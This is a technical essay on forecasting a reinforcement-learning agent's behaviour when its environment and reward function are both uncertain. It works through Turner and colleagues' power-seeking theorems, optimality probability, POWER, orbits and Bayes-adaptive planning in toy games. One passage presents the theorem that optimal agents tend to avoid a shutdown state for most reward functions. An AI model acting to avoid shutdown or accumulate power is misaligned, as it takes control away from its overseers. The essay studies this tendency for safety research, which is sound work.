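# Forecasting an agent's behaviour when both its environment and its reward function are uncertain

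## What is being forecast, and how it works when the environment is known

Forecasting an agent's behaviour means assigning probabilities to the actions it will take and the states of the world it will reach. One way to do this is to reason from the agent's goals. If the agent is capable enough to do whatever best serves its goals, then its goals and environment together determine what it will do, apart from chance and ties between equally good actions.

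Often the observer has neither description. A company may deploy a trained system without knowing exactly which objective it pursues, and the system may encounter environments that nobody has mapped. The observer can still make a forecast by assigning a probability to each candidate combination of environment and objective, working out the best behaviour under each, and adding up the probabilities of the candidates that lead to the same behaviour. Turner, Smith and colleagues developed a theory of such forecasts for the case where only the objective is unknown, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at NeurIPS in 2021). Their theory applies to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards. It also supplies most of the concepts used when both the environment and the objective are uncertain.

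### States, actions and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the agent is in a state s from a finite set S and picks an action a from a finite set A. The next state is drawn from a probability distribution T(s, a), which depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The environment consists of S, A and T, and does not include rewards.

A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number whenever it is in that state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, weights reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so later reward counts for less. At γ = ½, reward one step away counts half as much as reward now, and reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. An agent is called myopic when γ is near 0 and patient when γ is near 1. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state. It is optimal for R and γ if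 no other policy achieves a higher discounted total reward from any state.

The waiting game is a toy environment with five states. From *start*, the agent can go to *candy*, where it stays forever, or to *wait*. From *wait*, it must go to either *chocolate* or *hug* and stays there forever. Every action is deterministic, so the agent has only three possible paths.

A state visit distribution describes such a course by how often the agent is in each state, with later visits discounted. Write e(x) for the list of numbers that has a 1 in the place of state x and 0 everywhere else. The visit distribution of policy π from state s is then

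f(π, s) = Σₜ γᵗ · E[e(sₜ)],

where sₜ is the state at time t and E is the expected value over any chance in the transitions. In the waiting game the three visit distributions from *start* are:

- candy: e(start) + γ/(1−γ) · e(candy)
- chocolate: e(start) + γ · e(wait) + γ²/(1−γ) · e(chocolate)
- hug: e(start) + γ · e(wait) + γ²/(1−γ) · e(hug)

The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of its visit distribution times the reward. The environment alone determines which visit distributions are available, and the reward function determines which of them has the highest value.

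Suppose the rewards are 0 for *start*, 0.6 for *candy*, 0.2 for *wait*, 0.9 for *chocolate* and 0.3 for *hug*. At γ = 0.5, the discounted return is 0.6 for taking the candy and 0.55 for waiting for chocolate, so the optimal agent takes the candy. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 5.4 for candy and 7.47 for waiting, so it waits. The optimal choice changes at γ = 4/7. An observer who knew the reward function and the discount rate could forecast this agent's behaviour with certainty.

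### Optimality probability

Suppose the observer knows the environment and the discount rate but not the reward function, and has a prior D over reward functions. Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of action a in state s as the probability that, for a reward function R drawn from D, at least one optimal policy takes a in s. To forecast states, the observer uses the optimal policy for each R and the transition probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent is in state x at time t, then averages that chance over D.

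If the prior is certain that R gives every state the same reward, every action is optimal and has optimality probability 1. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so a forecast of actions needs an extra rule for how the agent breaks ties. Under a continuous prior, such as the one below, ties between courses that differ have probability zero.

Take the prior under which each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Call the reward of *candy* C, the reward of *wait* W, and the larger of the rewards of *chocolate* and *hug* L. The reward of *start* is the same on every course and drops out. From the next step on, candy is worth γC/(1−γ), and waiting is worth γW + γ²L/(1−γ). Multiplying both by (1−γ)/γ shows that waiting is optimal exactly when

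(1−γ)W + γL ≥ C.

The left side always lies between 0 and 1, and a uniform C falls below any fixed number x in that range with probability x. The probability that waiting is optimal therefore equals the average of the left side. W averages ½. The larger of two uniform draws averages ⅔. So

Pr(waiting is optimal) = (1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = ½ + γ/6.

As γ approaches 0, this probability tends to ½, because a myopic agent compares only the next rewards, W and C, and each is equally likely to be the larger. As γ approaches 1, it tends to ⅔, because a very patient agent cares only about the state in which it comes to rest. Each of the three resting places is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them are reached through *wait*. *Chocolate* and *hug* are interchangeable under this prior, so each is the final state with half the probability of *wait*.

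| Discount rate γ | Agent waits | Ends at candy | Ends at chocolate | Ends at hug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| 0.9 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| near 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

### POWER, and why it can disagree

Turner and colleagues also wanted a measure of how much a state lets an agent do. They start from the philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value V*(s, γ), the most that an agent with reward function R can get from s, measures its ability to achieve one goal, and an average over reward functions measures its ability across many. Their definition is

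POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

with the average taken over the prior. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which it has no control. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, where undivided totals would grow without limit. One action seeks more POWER than another when the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high.

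In the waiting game with uniform rewards, *candy* has POWER ½ at every discount rate, because a single uniform draw determines all of the agent's future reward from there. *Wait* has POWER ⅔, the expected value of the larger of two draws. Waiting therefore seeks more POWER than taking the candy, even for the myopic agent that waits only half the time. The POWER of *start* depends on the discount rate γ. It equals ⅔ + γ²/12, which rises from ⅔ at γ = 0 towards ¾, the expected value of the largest of three draws, as γ approaches 1.

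The action that leads to more POWER is not always the one more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample at γ = 1, understood as the limit of increasingly patient agents. Going north leads to a state with POWER ¾ and going north-east to one with POWER ⅔, yet north is optimal with probability only ⅓ and north-east with probability ⅔. These figures can be reproduced in a small environment where the agent can stay in the northern state forever or move on to the north-eastern state, which leads to two further resting places. The agent can reach all three resting places from the north, so the northern state's POWER is ¾. But with probability ⅔, one of the two further places has the highest reward, and the agent then goes north-east directly because going north first would delay it.

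The disagreement between optimality probability and POWER does not depend on detours. Suppose the waiting game is one step longer, so that *wait* leads to a corridor and the corridor leads to *chocolate* or *hug*. With γ = 0.2 and uniform rewards, waiting is optimal with probability 50.7%. If the rewards are instead drawn independently from a distribution tilted towards high values, in which the chance of a reward below x is x², waiting is worth 0.672 on average and *candy* 0.667, scaled as before. Yet waiting is better in only 48.9% of draws. Its value blends the rewards of several states, so it is seldom very low or very high, while the value of *candy* has the full spread of a single draw. Turner and colleagues compare the difference between the two measures to that between a median and a mean, since optimality probability records how often an action is best, regardless of the margin,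 while POWER averages the amounts.

Optimality probability is therefore the quantity to use when forecasting what an agent will do. POWER is a guide to it in some environments but misleading in others. The example also shows that the choice of prior matters, because changing the reward distribution reversed which action was more probable, even though the environment and discount rate stayed the same. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a theorem to the same effect.

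### Tendencies that hold for most priors

The forecast may depend on the prior, but Turner and colleagues used a device called the orbit to find results that hold, in a weaker sense, for every prior.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by permuting which states get which rewards. In the waiting game, a reward function that gives each of the five states a different reward has an orbit of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 reward functions. Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so the states it passes through do not count. *Candy* then has the highest reward of the three resting places in 40 members of the orbit, and *chocolate* or *hug* has it in the other 80. Distributions over reward functions also have orbits, because permuting the states turns one prior into another.

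"Most" has a technical meaning in this theory. One action tends to be optimal over another for most priors if, in the orbit of every prior, at least as many members make the first action strictly more likely to be optimal than the second as make it strictly less likely. The definition counts each member once. It doesn't settle whether an observer should also treat this count as a probability, and Turner and colleagues note that some members may be more likely than others to arise in practice.

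Swapping rewards shows why such counts are uneven. If *candy* is strictly the best resting place under some reward function, exchanging its reward with that of *chocolate* gives another member of the same orbit, under which waiting is strictly best. Exchanging the rewards of *candy* and *hug* gives a second such member. No two of these swaps produce the same reward function, so every orbit contains at least twice as many reward functions that strictly favour waiting as ones that strictly favour candy. This argument does not depend on how likely any reward function is.

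The general theorem concerns long-run outcomes. A long-run outcome is the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the limit of infinitely many steps; mathematically it is the limit of (1−γ) · f(π, s) as γ approaches 1. Resting at *candy* forever is one such outcome, and alternating forever between two states would be another. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run outcomes available from the same state. The theorem has two conditions:

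- D contains a copy of D′. That is, one can exchange some pairs of states, leaving all others alone, so that every outcome in D′ becomes an outcome in D.
- The outcomes in D and D′ have no states in common with the remaining outcomes, not counting remaining outcomes that are never uniquely best under any reward function.

Under these conditions, for most priors, some outcome in D is at least as likely to maximise average reward as some outcome in D′. The reverse does not hold for most priors if D also has an outcome outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function. In the waiting game, D consists of resting at *chocolate* and resting at *hug*, and D′ consists of resting at *candy*. Swapping *candy* and *chocolate* gives the copy of D′ within D. Resting at *hug* is outside that copy and is uniquely best for some reward function, so the reverse does not hold for most priors in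 this game.

Turner and colleagues' example has eight states. From its starting point the agent can shut down permanently, enter a left room, or enter a right room. Each room has an entrance and two inner states. The agent can remain in either inner state of the right room, but in only one of the left room's. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers a reward function that gives 3 to shutdown, 2 to each inner state on the left, 1 to each on the right and 0 elsewhere. An optimal agent with this reward function shuts down. If the rewards of shutdown and one inner state on the right are exchanged, it goes right instead. The 2021 theorems guarantee that avoiding shutdown maximises average reward for at least half of every orbit. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the guarantee to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*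 (2022), using the fact that several different exchanges are available.

This connects to the earlier figure of ⅔ because permuting the states does not change a prior with independent, identically distributed rewards. The orbit of such a prior contains only that prior, so a tendency that holds for most priors in each orbit must hold for it.

The theorem concerns where the agent ends up, and Turner and colleagues warn against using it to predict the route. In their example, average-optimal policies tend not to keep a robot idle in the middle of a room forever, but the robot may well pass through that spot. Inferring actions from outcomes is safe when two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Shutdown fits this pattern when the model represents it as a single state with no exit.

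The theorem also applies to average reward, the limit as the discount rate approaches 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that whenever the prior is continuous, the probability that a course is best for average reward equals the probability that it is best at every discount rate close enough to 1. How close the rate must be depends on the reward function, so the forecast at any fixed rate below 1 can still differ from the one for average reward. In the waiting game with uniform rewards, for example, the agent waits with probability 0.650 at γ = 0.9 and ⅔ in the limit. Turner and colleagues have a second result that covers every discount rate, but it requires one action to offer a copy of the other's entire visit distributions, including the states along the way, which is a harder condition to meet. The waiting game doesn't meet it, because the agent settles at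 *candy* after one step and needs two to settle anywhere else. This made it possible for the lengthened game to favour candy. If the agent could also remain at *wait* forever, the condition would be met, and waiting would tend to be optimal at every discount rate.

All of these results assume that the agent acts optimally and that the environment is fixed. An orbit permutes rewards among states without changing the transitions. The forecast for the waiting game, however, depends on the transitions as much as on the rewards. With n resting places behind *wait* and independent uniform rewards, a very patient agent waits with probability n/(n+1), which is ½ if only *hug* lies there and 10/11 if there are ten resting places. An observer who has never seen what lies behind *wait* does not know which probability to use. Turner's thesis leaves open how to treat a joint distribution over environments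 and rewards. To use such a distribution, an observer must first know whether the agent is equally uncertain about the environment.

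## Deciding whether the agent knows its environment

An agent may know its environment even when the observer does not. A warehouse robot that has made deliveries in one building for a year has learned which doors are locked, while the company monitoring it from another city may not have a floor plan. On its first day, the robot knew no more than the company. The robot's first day and its behaviour a year later need different forecasts, because an agent can adapt its choices only to facts it knows.

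An informed agent knows which environment it is in. An uninformed agent has its own probability distribution over environments and maximises expected reward under it. Both agents know their own reward function, and the observer knows neither the reward function nor the environment.

### A formula for each agent

The observer's joint prior p(M, R) is a probability distribution over pairs of a candidate environment M and a reward function R. Choosing this prior is a separate problem, so we assume for now that the observer has one.

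For an informed agent, the observer finds the optimal policy π*(M, R) for every pair, works out where it leads in that environment, and averages the results:

Pr(sₜ = x) = Σ p(M, R) · Pr(sₜ = x | M, π*(M, R)).

The sum runs over all pairs, and an integral replaces it when rewards vary continuously. With only one candidate environment, the forecast is the same as for a known environment.

An uninformed agent cannot pick a different policy for each environment. It needs a single policy that does well on average. Let q(M) be the probability that the agent itself gives to M, and let V(π; M, R) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in M. The agent follows

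π*(q, R) = the policy π with the highest Σ q(M) · V(π; M, R),

where π may depend on everything the agent has seen so far. The observer then runs this one policy in every candidate environment:

Pr(sₜ = x) = Σ p(M, R) · Pr(sₜ = x | M, π*(q, R)).

The agent acts on its own distribution q over environments M, while the observer uses a distribution p, which may differ from q, to judge how likely each consequence is. If the agent shares the observer's joint prior and knows its own reward function R, then q(M) equals p(M | R). This reduces to p(M) when the observer treats environments and rewards as independent.

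An agent that knows its environment does at least as well on average as one that has only accurate probabilities about it, since the first agent could always ignore what it knows. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) state this bound in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* and note that the two agents do equally well when, for example, the prior contains only the true environment.

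The forecast for an informed agent can give probability 0 to a state that an uninformed agent is certain to reach. Suppose there are two equally likely environments and three buttons, and the agent presses one button once. In one environment, the left button leads to a prize worth 1 and the right button to an empty box worth 0. In the other, the two are swapped. The middle button leads to a consolation prize worth 0.6 in both. An informed agent presses whichever of left or right leads to the prize worth 1. An uninformed agent expects 0.5 from either of those buttons, so it presses the middle one.

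*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a less artificial case. A robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. Following the map was better in every training zoo, because the robot had learned to read those maps perfectly. But if it misreads the maps of more than 5% of new zoos, peeking gives the higher expected return.

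### How an uninformed agent plans

For example, an agent might be in a hallway with a door. The hallway has reward 0, the room behind the door has reward 1, and a sofa has reward 0.6. The agent can stay in the room or on the sofa forever. The door is either unlocked and opens at the first try, or permanently locked. The agent assigns probability ½ to each possibility.

A rule based only on the agent's current state is too crude here, because the agent is in the hallway both before it tries the door and after a failed try, but has a reason to touch the handle only before the try. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) makes the general point that the best policy depends on both the current state and the agent's belief about the environment, and on nothing else. Bayes-adaptive planning therefore makes the belief part of the state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, credits this model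 to Duff (2002) and calls the combination of state and belief a hyper-state.

Let b(M) be the agent's current probability for environment M, so b initially equals q. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s.

- Its chance of arriving at s′ is an average over the environments it still considers possible: Pr(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ b(M) · T_M(s′ | s, a), where T_M gives the transition probabilities in M.
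- Once it has arrived at s′, Bayes' rule gives it a new belief b′. Each b′(M) is proportional to b(M) · T_M(s′ | s, a), so an environment loses probability if it made the observed step unlikely.
- The value of a hyper-state combines the reward now with the best expected value afterwards: V(s, b) = R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ Pr(s′ | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′), with the sum over next states.

Each action now has known probabilities of leading to each hyper-state, so the enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP with a known environment. The equation for V is its Bellman equation, the usual recursive condition for optimal value. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the subject, gives the same construction and adds that solving it exactly is computationally intractable. One reason is the number of possible histories. With five states and two actions, each step can have ten continuations, which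 gives up to ten billion histories after ten steps.

The door example is small enough to solve by hand. After one failed try, the agent is certain that the door is locked and goes to the sofa. Going straight to the sofa is worth 0.6 per step when future reward is multiplied by (1−γ)/γ. Trying the door first is worth 1 with probability ½. Otherwise the agent spends a step in the hallway without reward and then goes to the sofa, which is worth 0.6γ. Trying the door is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.3γ on average. If γ is above ⅓, this exceeds 0.6 and the agent tries the door exactly once.

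An informed agent would get 0.8 on average by going to the room when the door is unlocked and to the sofa when it is locked. The uninformed agent gets 0.3(1−γ) less because of the failed try, a gap that disappears as γ approaches 1. Both agents also end up in the same places. When a patient agent can test its environment and then undo the test, its ignorance hardly matters for forecasting where it ends up, but it matters much more when the test can't be undone.

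### The error of averaging the environments first

There is a tempting shortcut. One could average the transition probabilities of all the candidates,

T̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ q(M) · T_M(s′ | s, a),

and solve the resulting single environment by ordinary methods. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, describe this as the simplest algorithm for finding one policy to use across several weighted models. As a forecast it can be badly wrong.

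In the averaged environment, each try opens the door with probability ½, independently of earlier tries. The door therefore opens within n tries with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 87.5% for three tries and 99.9% for ten. The correct probability is ½ for any number of tries, because whether the door can be opened does not change from one try to the next.

The shortcut also mispredicts the agent's behaviour. In the averaged environment, a patient agent keeps trying the door until it opens and expects a long-run reward of 1 per step. But there is a one-half probability that the real door never opens, so an agent that kept trying would average 0.5, which is worse than going straight to the sofa. The Bayes-adaptive agent gives up after one failure and averages 0.8.

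An algorithm that keeps the models separate must also update their weights, because just being in a certain state can be evidence about which model is true. Su and Petrik discuss an algorithm called Weight-Select-Update, which calculates the value of each action in each model but always combines those values using the initial probabilities. Their own algorithm tracks the joint probability of each model and each state at each time step. In the door example, if an agent has tried the door and is still in the hallway, the corrected weights give the unlocked environment a probability of 0.

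Ghosh and colleagues found real trained agents that repeat themselves in the same way. They turned a set of clothing photographs into a game in which the agent guesses what a picture shows until it is right, with a reward of −1 for each wrong guess. They trained an agent with DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on new pictures. If its first guess was wrong, it made the same guess at every later step. Two variants, one that guessed at random after the first error and one that worked through the labels by elimination, did better, although all three had performed equally well in training.

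A forecaster should therefore not assume that a trained agent will act like the uninformed agent in the formula just because it does not know its environment. The trained agent may never have learned to use what it finds out. A 2023 author's note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the companion essay to Turner and colleagues' theory, goes further. It describes the essay as correct in its narrow technical claims but irrelevant in practice to AI alignment, because the essay gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

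The correct way to combine environments is to keep each one whole. This works because of a property that Kosoy (2019) proves in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. If the agent faces one environment with probability p and another with probability 1−p, any policy's distribution over histories is the same weighted mixture of the distributions it would produce in each. For the door, half the weight goes to histories in which it opens at once and half to histories in which it never opens. Histories in which it opens at the fourth try get no weight, though they are quite possible in the averaged environment.

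Averaging transitions is harmless for an uninformed agent when nothing the agent has seen so far is informative about the next transition. It can never model an agent that is gathering information, because the averaged environment has fixed, known probabilities, so the agent has nothing to learn.

### The waiting game with an unknown environment

In the original waiting game, the agent can always choose between *chocolate* and *hug* once it has waited. Suppose instead that it gets this choice only with probability ½, and that otherwise *wait* leads to a *dead end*, an additional state where the agent stays forever. The agent cannot return from *wait* to *start*. All rewards, including that of the dead end, are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The agent is very patient, so only the reward of the state where it ends up matters. Neither Turner and colleagues nor the companion essay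 works out this version, but its figures follow from the two formulas.

As before, C is the reward of *candy* and L is the larger of the rewards of *chocolate* and *hug*. Let D be the reward of the dead end. An informed agent compares C with L if the environment is open, so that waiting leads to a choice between *chocolate* and *hug*, and C with D if it is closed. In the open environment, the three resting places are equally likely to be best, at ⅓ each. In the closed environment, *candy* and the dead end each have probability ½ of being best. Averaging the two environments with equal weight, the agent ends at *candy* with probability 5/12, at *chocolate* and *hug* with probability 1/6 each, and at the dead end with probability 1/4.

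An uninformed agent that also gives each environment probability ½ compares C with the expected reward of waiting, (L + D)/2. Because C is uniform, the probability of waiting is again the average of that reward. L averages ⅔ and D averages ½, so the agent waits with probability 7/12 and takes the candy with probability 5/12. Half the time it waits, it reaches the dead end, which therefore has probability 7/24. *Chocolate* and *hug* together have probability 7/24 as well.

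| Agent | Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Uninformed, with even odds | 5/12 | 7/48 | 7/48 | 7/24 |
| Uninformed and wrongly certain that waiting opens the choice | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Uninformed and maximising its worst case | 7/12 | 5/48 | 5/48 | 5/24 |

The uninformed agent reaches the dead end more often because it sometimes passes up the candy and waits in the hope of chocolate, then finds a dead end that it likes less than the candy. An informed agent goes to the dead end only if it prefers the dead end to the candy.

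The two agents take the candy equally often only because the rewards are uniformly distributed. Let F(x) be the probability that C falls below x. Averaged over the possible values of L and D, the informed agent's probability of waiting is the mean of F(L) and F(D), while the uninformed agent's is F((L + D)/2). These are equal when F is a straight line, as it is for the uniform distribution. If the chance of a reward below x is x², high rewards are more common. The informed agent still takes the candy 41.7% of the time, because its choice depends only on how the independent rewards rank, but the uninformed agent takes it 44.2% of the time. If the chance is √x, low rewards are more common and the uninformed agent takes the candy 37.9% of the time.

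The agent in the third row of the table is sure that waiting will give it a choice, so the observer forecasts that it will wait with probability ⅔. The observer itself gives the choice only an even chance of being there, so it expects the agent to hit the dead end half of the times it waits. In general, an agent that gives the open environment probability q waits with probability ½ + q/6. The observer multiplies this by its own probability that the environment is closed to get the probability that the agent hits the dead end.

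Some agents that are unsure of their environment do not maximise an average. Su and Petrik describe robust planning, which maximises the return under the worst plausible model and tends to produce overly cautious policies. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) considers a related standard, in which a policy's expected payoff must reach a threshold in every environment. (A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is one in which the agent may not see the full state.) In the waiting game, an agent that maximises its worst case waits only if both L and D are at least as high as C, which happens with probability 5/12, so it takes the candy in 7/12 of cases. An observer who mistakes an agent that maximises the average for a cautious one would be wrong about its first move fairly often.

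If the observer doesn't know whether the agent is informed, the observer can average the forecasts for the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. If the informed agent and the uninformed agent in the first two rows are equally likely, the dead end has probability 13/48. The same method covers a partly informed agent, whose initial belief q depends more or less reliably on the true environment.

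### What a look is worth

We can add a sign at *start* that shows whether the environment is open or closed. Reading it takes no time and has no reward of its own. An informed agent never gains from reading it, and an uninformed agent gains only if the sign could change its choice, so waiting must be best in one environment and candy in the other. This happens when C lies strictly between D and L.

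With four independent uniform rewards, the probability that C exceeds D is ½. Subtracting the ¼ probability that C is the highest of all four leaves ¼ for the order D < C < L. The opposite order, L < C < D, requires the dead end to have the highest reward and the candy the second highest, which has probability ¼ · ⅓ = 1/12. Reading the sign is therefore strictly worthwhile for ¼ + 1/12 = ⅓ of reward functions.

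For the remaining reward functions, the agent is indifferent to reading the sign because doing so doesn't affect where it ends up. *Candy* beats both alternatives for 1/4 of reward functions, and waiting is better in both environments for 5/12. With the sign present, the forecast of final states is therefore the same for uninformed and informed agents, with *chocolate* and *hug* at 1/6 each and the dead end at 1/4. The forecasts of actions still differ because only an uninformed agent has a reason to read the sign, so seeing an agent read it is evidence about what the agent knows.

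The gain from looking is small on average. Before the choice, the informed agent expects a reward of 17/24 per step and the uninformed one 11/16, a difference of 1/48. Among the reward functions for which looking helps, the average gain is 1/16. For a single reward function, the gain is half the distance from C to the nearer of L and D, which is at most ¼. If reading the sign permanently reduced the agent's reward by more than ¼ per step, it would not be worthwhile under any reward function in this prior, and the uninformed forecast would again apply in full.

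### When nothing the agent sees can help

In the hallway, a patient agent could learn everything it needed by trying the door. Kosoy gives a pair of environments that an agent cannot tell apart, however much it tests, even though it can undo every move. Each environment has three states, with rewards ½, 0 and 1, and the agent starts in the one worth ½. It has two actions, plus and minus. In one environment, plus always leads to the state worth 1 and minus to the state worth 0. In the other, these outcomes are swapped. The agent gets the same observation in every state and never sees its reward.

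An informed agent presses the right button every time and has a total value of ½ + γ/(1−γ). If the two environments are equally likely, an uninformed agent expects ½ at every step whatever it does, for a total of ½/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, these totals are 9.5 and 5. The gap grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the uninformed agent never learns which environment it is in.

A slight imbalance in the prior makes the observer's two forecasts very different. Suppose the agent and the observer both assign probability 0.6 to the environment in which plus is right. The informed agent presses plus with probability 0.6 and is always in the best state from the first step on. The uninformed agent presses plus forever and is in the best state with probability 0.6. If the prior probability is exactly ½, all of the uninformed agent's policies are equally good, and the formula gives no forecast of its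 actions unless we add a rule for breaking ties.

Kosoy also shows why an observer should not simplify the problem by replacing the hidden reward with the agent's estimate of it. The replacement does not change an uninformed agent's expected value under any policy. In this example, however, the estimated reward is ½ everywhere when the environments are equally likely, so an informed agent that maximised it would have no reason to prefer either button, and the observer could no longer forecast which one it would press. Kosoy traces the difficulty to the two states worth 0 and 1, which have different rewards but which the agent cannot tell apart, and proposes defining rewards only over states that differ in what an agent could observe by interacting with them. Some experiment can then give an unbiased estimate of the reward, though the agent may lose something by running it.

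### Choosing among lotteries over histories

Turner and colleagues' orbit theorems assume that the agent sees the full state of a known environment, and their paper left partially observable environments to future work. Turner later found that much weaker assumptions are enough. The theorems apply to any agent that chooses from a finite set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), assigns each outcome a numerical utility, and maximises expected utility.

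An uninformed agent fits this description. Let a history h be everything it observes up to some final time step. If there are finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many histories and finitely many deterministic plans for responding to them. Each plan π corresponds to one lottery,

ℓ(h) = Σ q(M) · Pr(h | M, π),

and its expected utility is Σ ℓ(h) · u(h), where u(h) is the utility of h. This has the same form as the value of a policy in a known environment, where a visit distribution multiplies the rewards. The lottery has already absorbed the agent's uncertainty about the environment, so one can compare sets of lotteries by exchanging outcomes, just as Turner and colleagues compared sets of visit distributions by exchanging states.

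The results can be much stronger for utilities over histories than for rewards over states. For example, an agent might see a black-and-white image of four pixels and flip one pixel at each of three steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, the image freezes permanently. That leaves one possible history, whereas flipping the second pixel first leaves 4 × 4 = 16. In every orbit, at least 16/17 of utility functions make flipping the second pixel at least as good as freezing the image. With more steps, the fraction rapidly approaches 1. But the tendency vanishes if a history also includes the agent's actions, because the agent can still choose among 16 sequences of actions after the image freezes, and each can have its own utility.

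A discounted sum of rewards is one way to assign utilities to histories, but swapping the utilities of two histories usually gives a utility function that is no longer a discounted sum of rewards. So a result that holds for most utility functions over histories may not hold for most reward functions.

Uncertainty about the environment can also break the symmetry that the theorems require. Turner and colleagues warned that irregular randomness makes it hard to find one set of outcomes inside another, and an uninformed agent's uncertainty has the same effect. In the waiting game with the dead end, taking the candy has a certain outcome, while both ways of waiting have uncertain ones. Exchanging states can't make a certain outcome uncertain, so we can't use the theorem to determine which choice is more often optimal.

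The tendency to wait can reverse if the agent does not know its environment. The rewards 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0 can be assigned to the four resting places in 24 ways, which form an orbit. For an informed agent, waiting is best in 16 of these assignments if the environment is open and in 12 if it is closed, an average of 7/12. An uninformed agent that considers the two environments equally likely takes the candy in all 6 assignments that give the dead end 0, and waits in all 6 that give the candy 0. In the other 12, either *chocolate* or *hug* has reward 0. The agent takes the candy in the 8 of these where the candy's reward is 1 or 0.9, because 0.9 is more than the average of 1 and 0.7. It therefore takes the candy in 14 of the 24 assignments, or 7/12.

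The theorem also applies when both options are gambles with the same probabilities. Suppose the candy wrapper is empty with probability ½. If we swap the rewards of *candy* and *chocolate*, and swap those of the empty wrapper and the dead end, the gamble on candy becomes one of the two gambles that waiting offers. Waiting is therefore at least as good as taking the candy for at least half of the reward functions in every orbit.

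## Choosing the joint prior over environments and rewards

Both forecasting formulas take the joint prior p(M, R) as given. To write one down, an observer first settles how the agent's situation appears as states and actions. The observer then lists or generates environments with those states and actions, and finally gives each environment a distribution over reward functions. If E stands for the encoding, this order corresponds to the factorisation

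p(E, M, R) = p(E) · p(M | E) · p(R | M, E).

Every environment includes its own states and actions, so M already contains E and the product is the joint prior p(M, R). The encoding has to come first because a reward function assigns numbers to states, and the observer can't tell which reward functions are possible until it knows what the states are.

### What counts as a state

An encoding represents the real situation as states and actions. For a robot, a state might be the current set of camera images, and an action might be a number from 1 to 10 sent to its motors.

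If the prior gives every state an independent reward, the encoding can greatly change the forecast. In the original waiting game, a very patient agent waits with probability ⅔. If the candy instead comes in three colours, each a state with its own reward, and the agent can choose the colour, then five end states are equally likely to be best. Only two of them, *chocolate* and *hug*, can be reached by waiting, so the agent waits with probability 2/5. If a machine picks the colour at random, the agent compares the better of *chocolate* and *hug* with the average of the three colours. The larger of two uniform draws from [0, 1] exceeds a number a with probability 1 − a², and a² averages 5/18 when a is the mean of three such draws, so the agent waits with probability 13/18, or 72%.

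Turner argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that this sensitivity does not make forecasts arbitrary. In his example, the video game Pac-Man without its usual score, the game stays on a game-over screen forever once a ghost catches the player, so most reward functions make it optimal for a patient agent to avoid the ghost. A sceptic could claim that this screen is really "5 googolplex" different states. Turner accepts that optimal agents would then tend to die at once, because dying would offer the most choice. But the claim is about the agent's inputs, so anyone who knows the encoding can check that it is false. Once the encodings of states and actions are fixed, the task determines the transition probabilities, provided that the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action.

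Designers choose the encoding, and many encodings can suit the same task. A crude version of Pac-Man might have only three states: the start, caught by the ghost, and alive forever. Avoiding the ghost would then lead to one final state, the same number as dying. Turner, who does not claim that any single encoding is correct, thinks the forecaster should start from the real dynamics, form beliefs about what kind of agent people will build, and then form beliefs about rewards for each kind. For example, if an observer thinks the agent is equally likely to treat the three colours of candy as separate options or as one state, the observer would average 2/5 and 2/3 and forecast an 8/15 probability that the agent waits.

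### The action-log objection

Ofer Givoli raised a harder problem in discussions with Turner. A student might write down every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, so the state graph becomes a tree.

The waiting game shows how this changes the forecast. The agent has two buttons. At *start*, left leads to *candy* and right to *wait*. At *wait*, left leads to *chocolate* and right to *hug*. At *candy*, neither button does anything. If the state also includes a log of the first two presses, *candy* splits into two states, one logged left–left and the other left–right, while *chocolate* and *hug* each have only one possible log. Each first press can then lead to two final states. With independent uniform rewards on the logged states, the agent waits with probability ½ at every discount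 rate, instead of ½ + γ/6. The POWER of *candy* after the first press rises from ½ to ⅔, the same as that of *wait*. Longer logs keep the two equal because each further press doubles the number of final states after either first press. If the tree branches in the same way forever, POWER is equal in every state.

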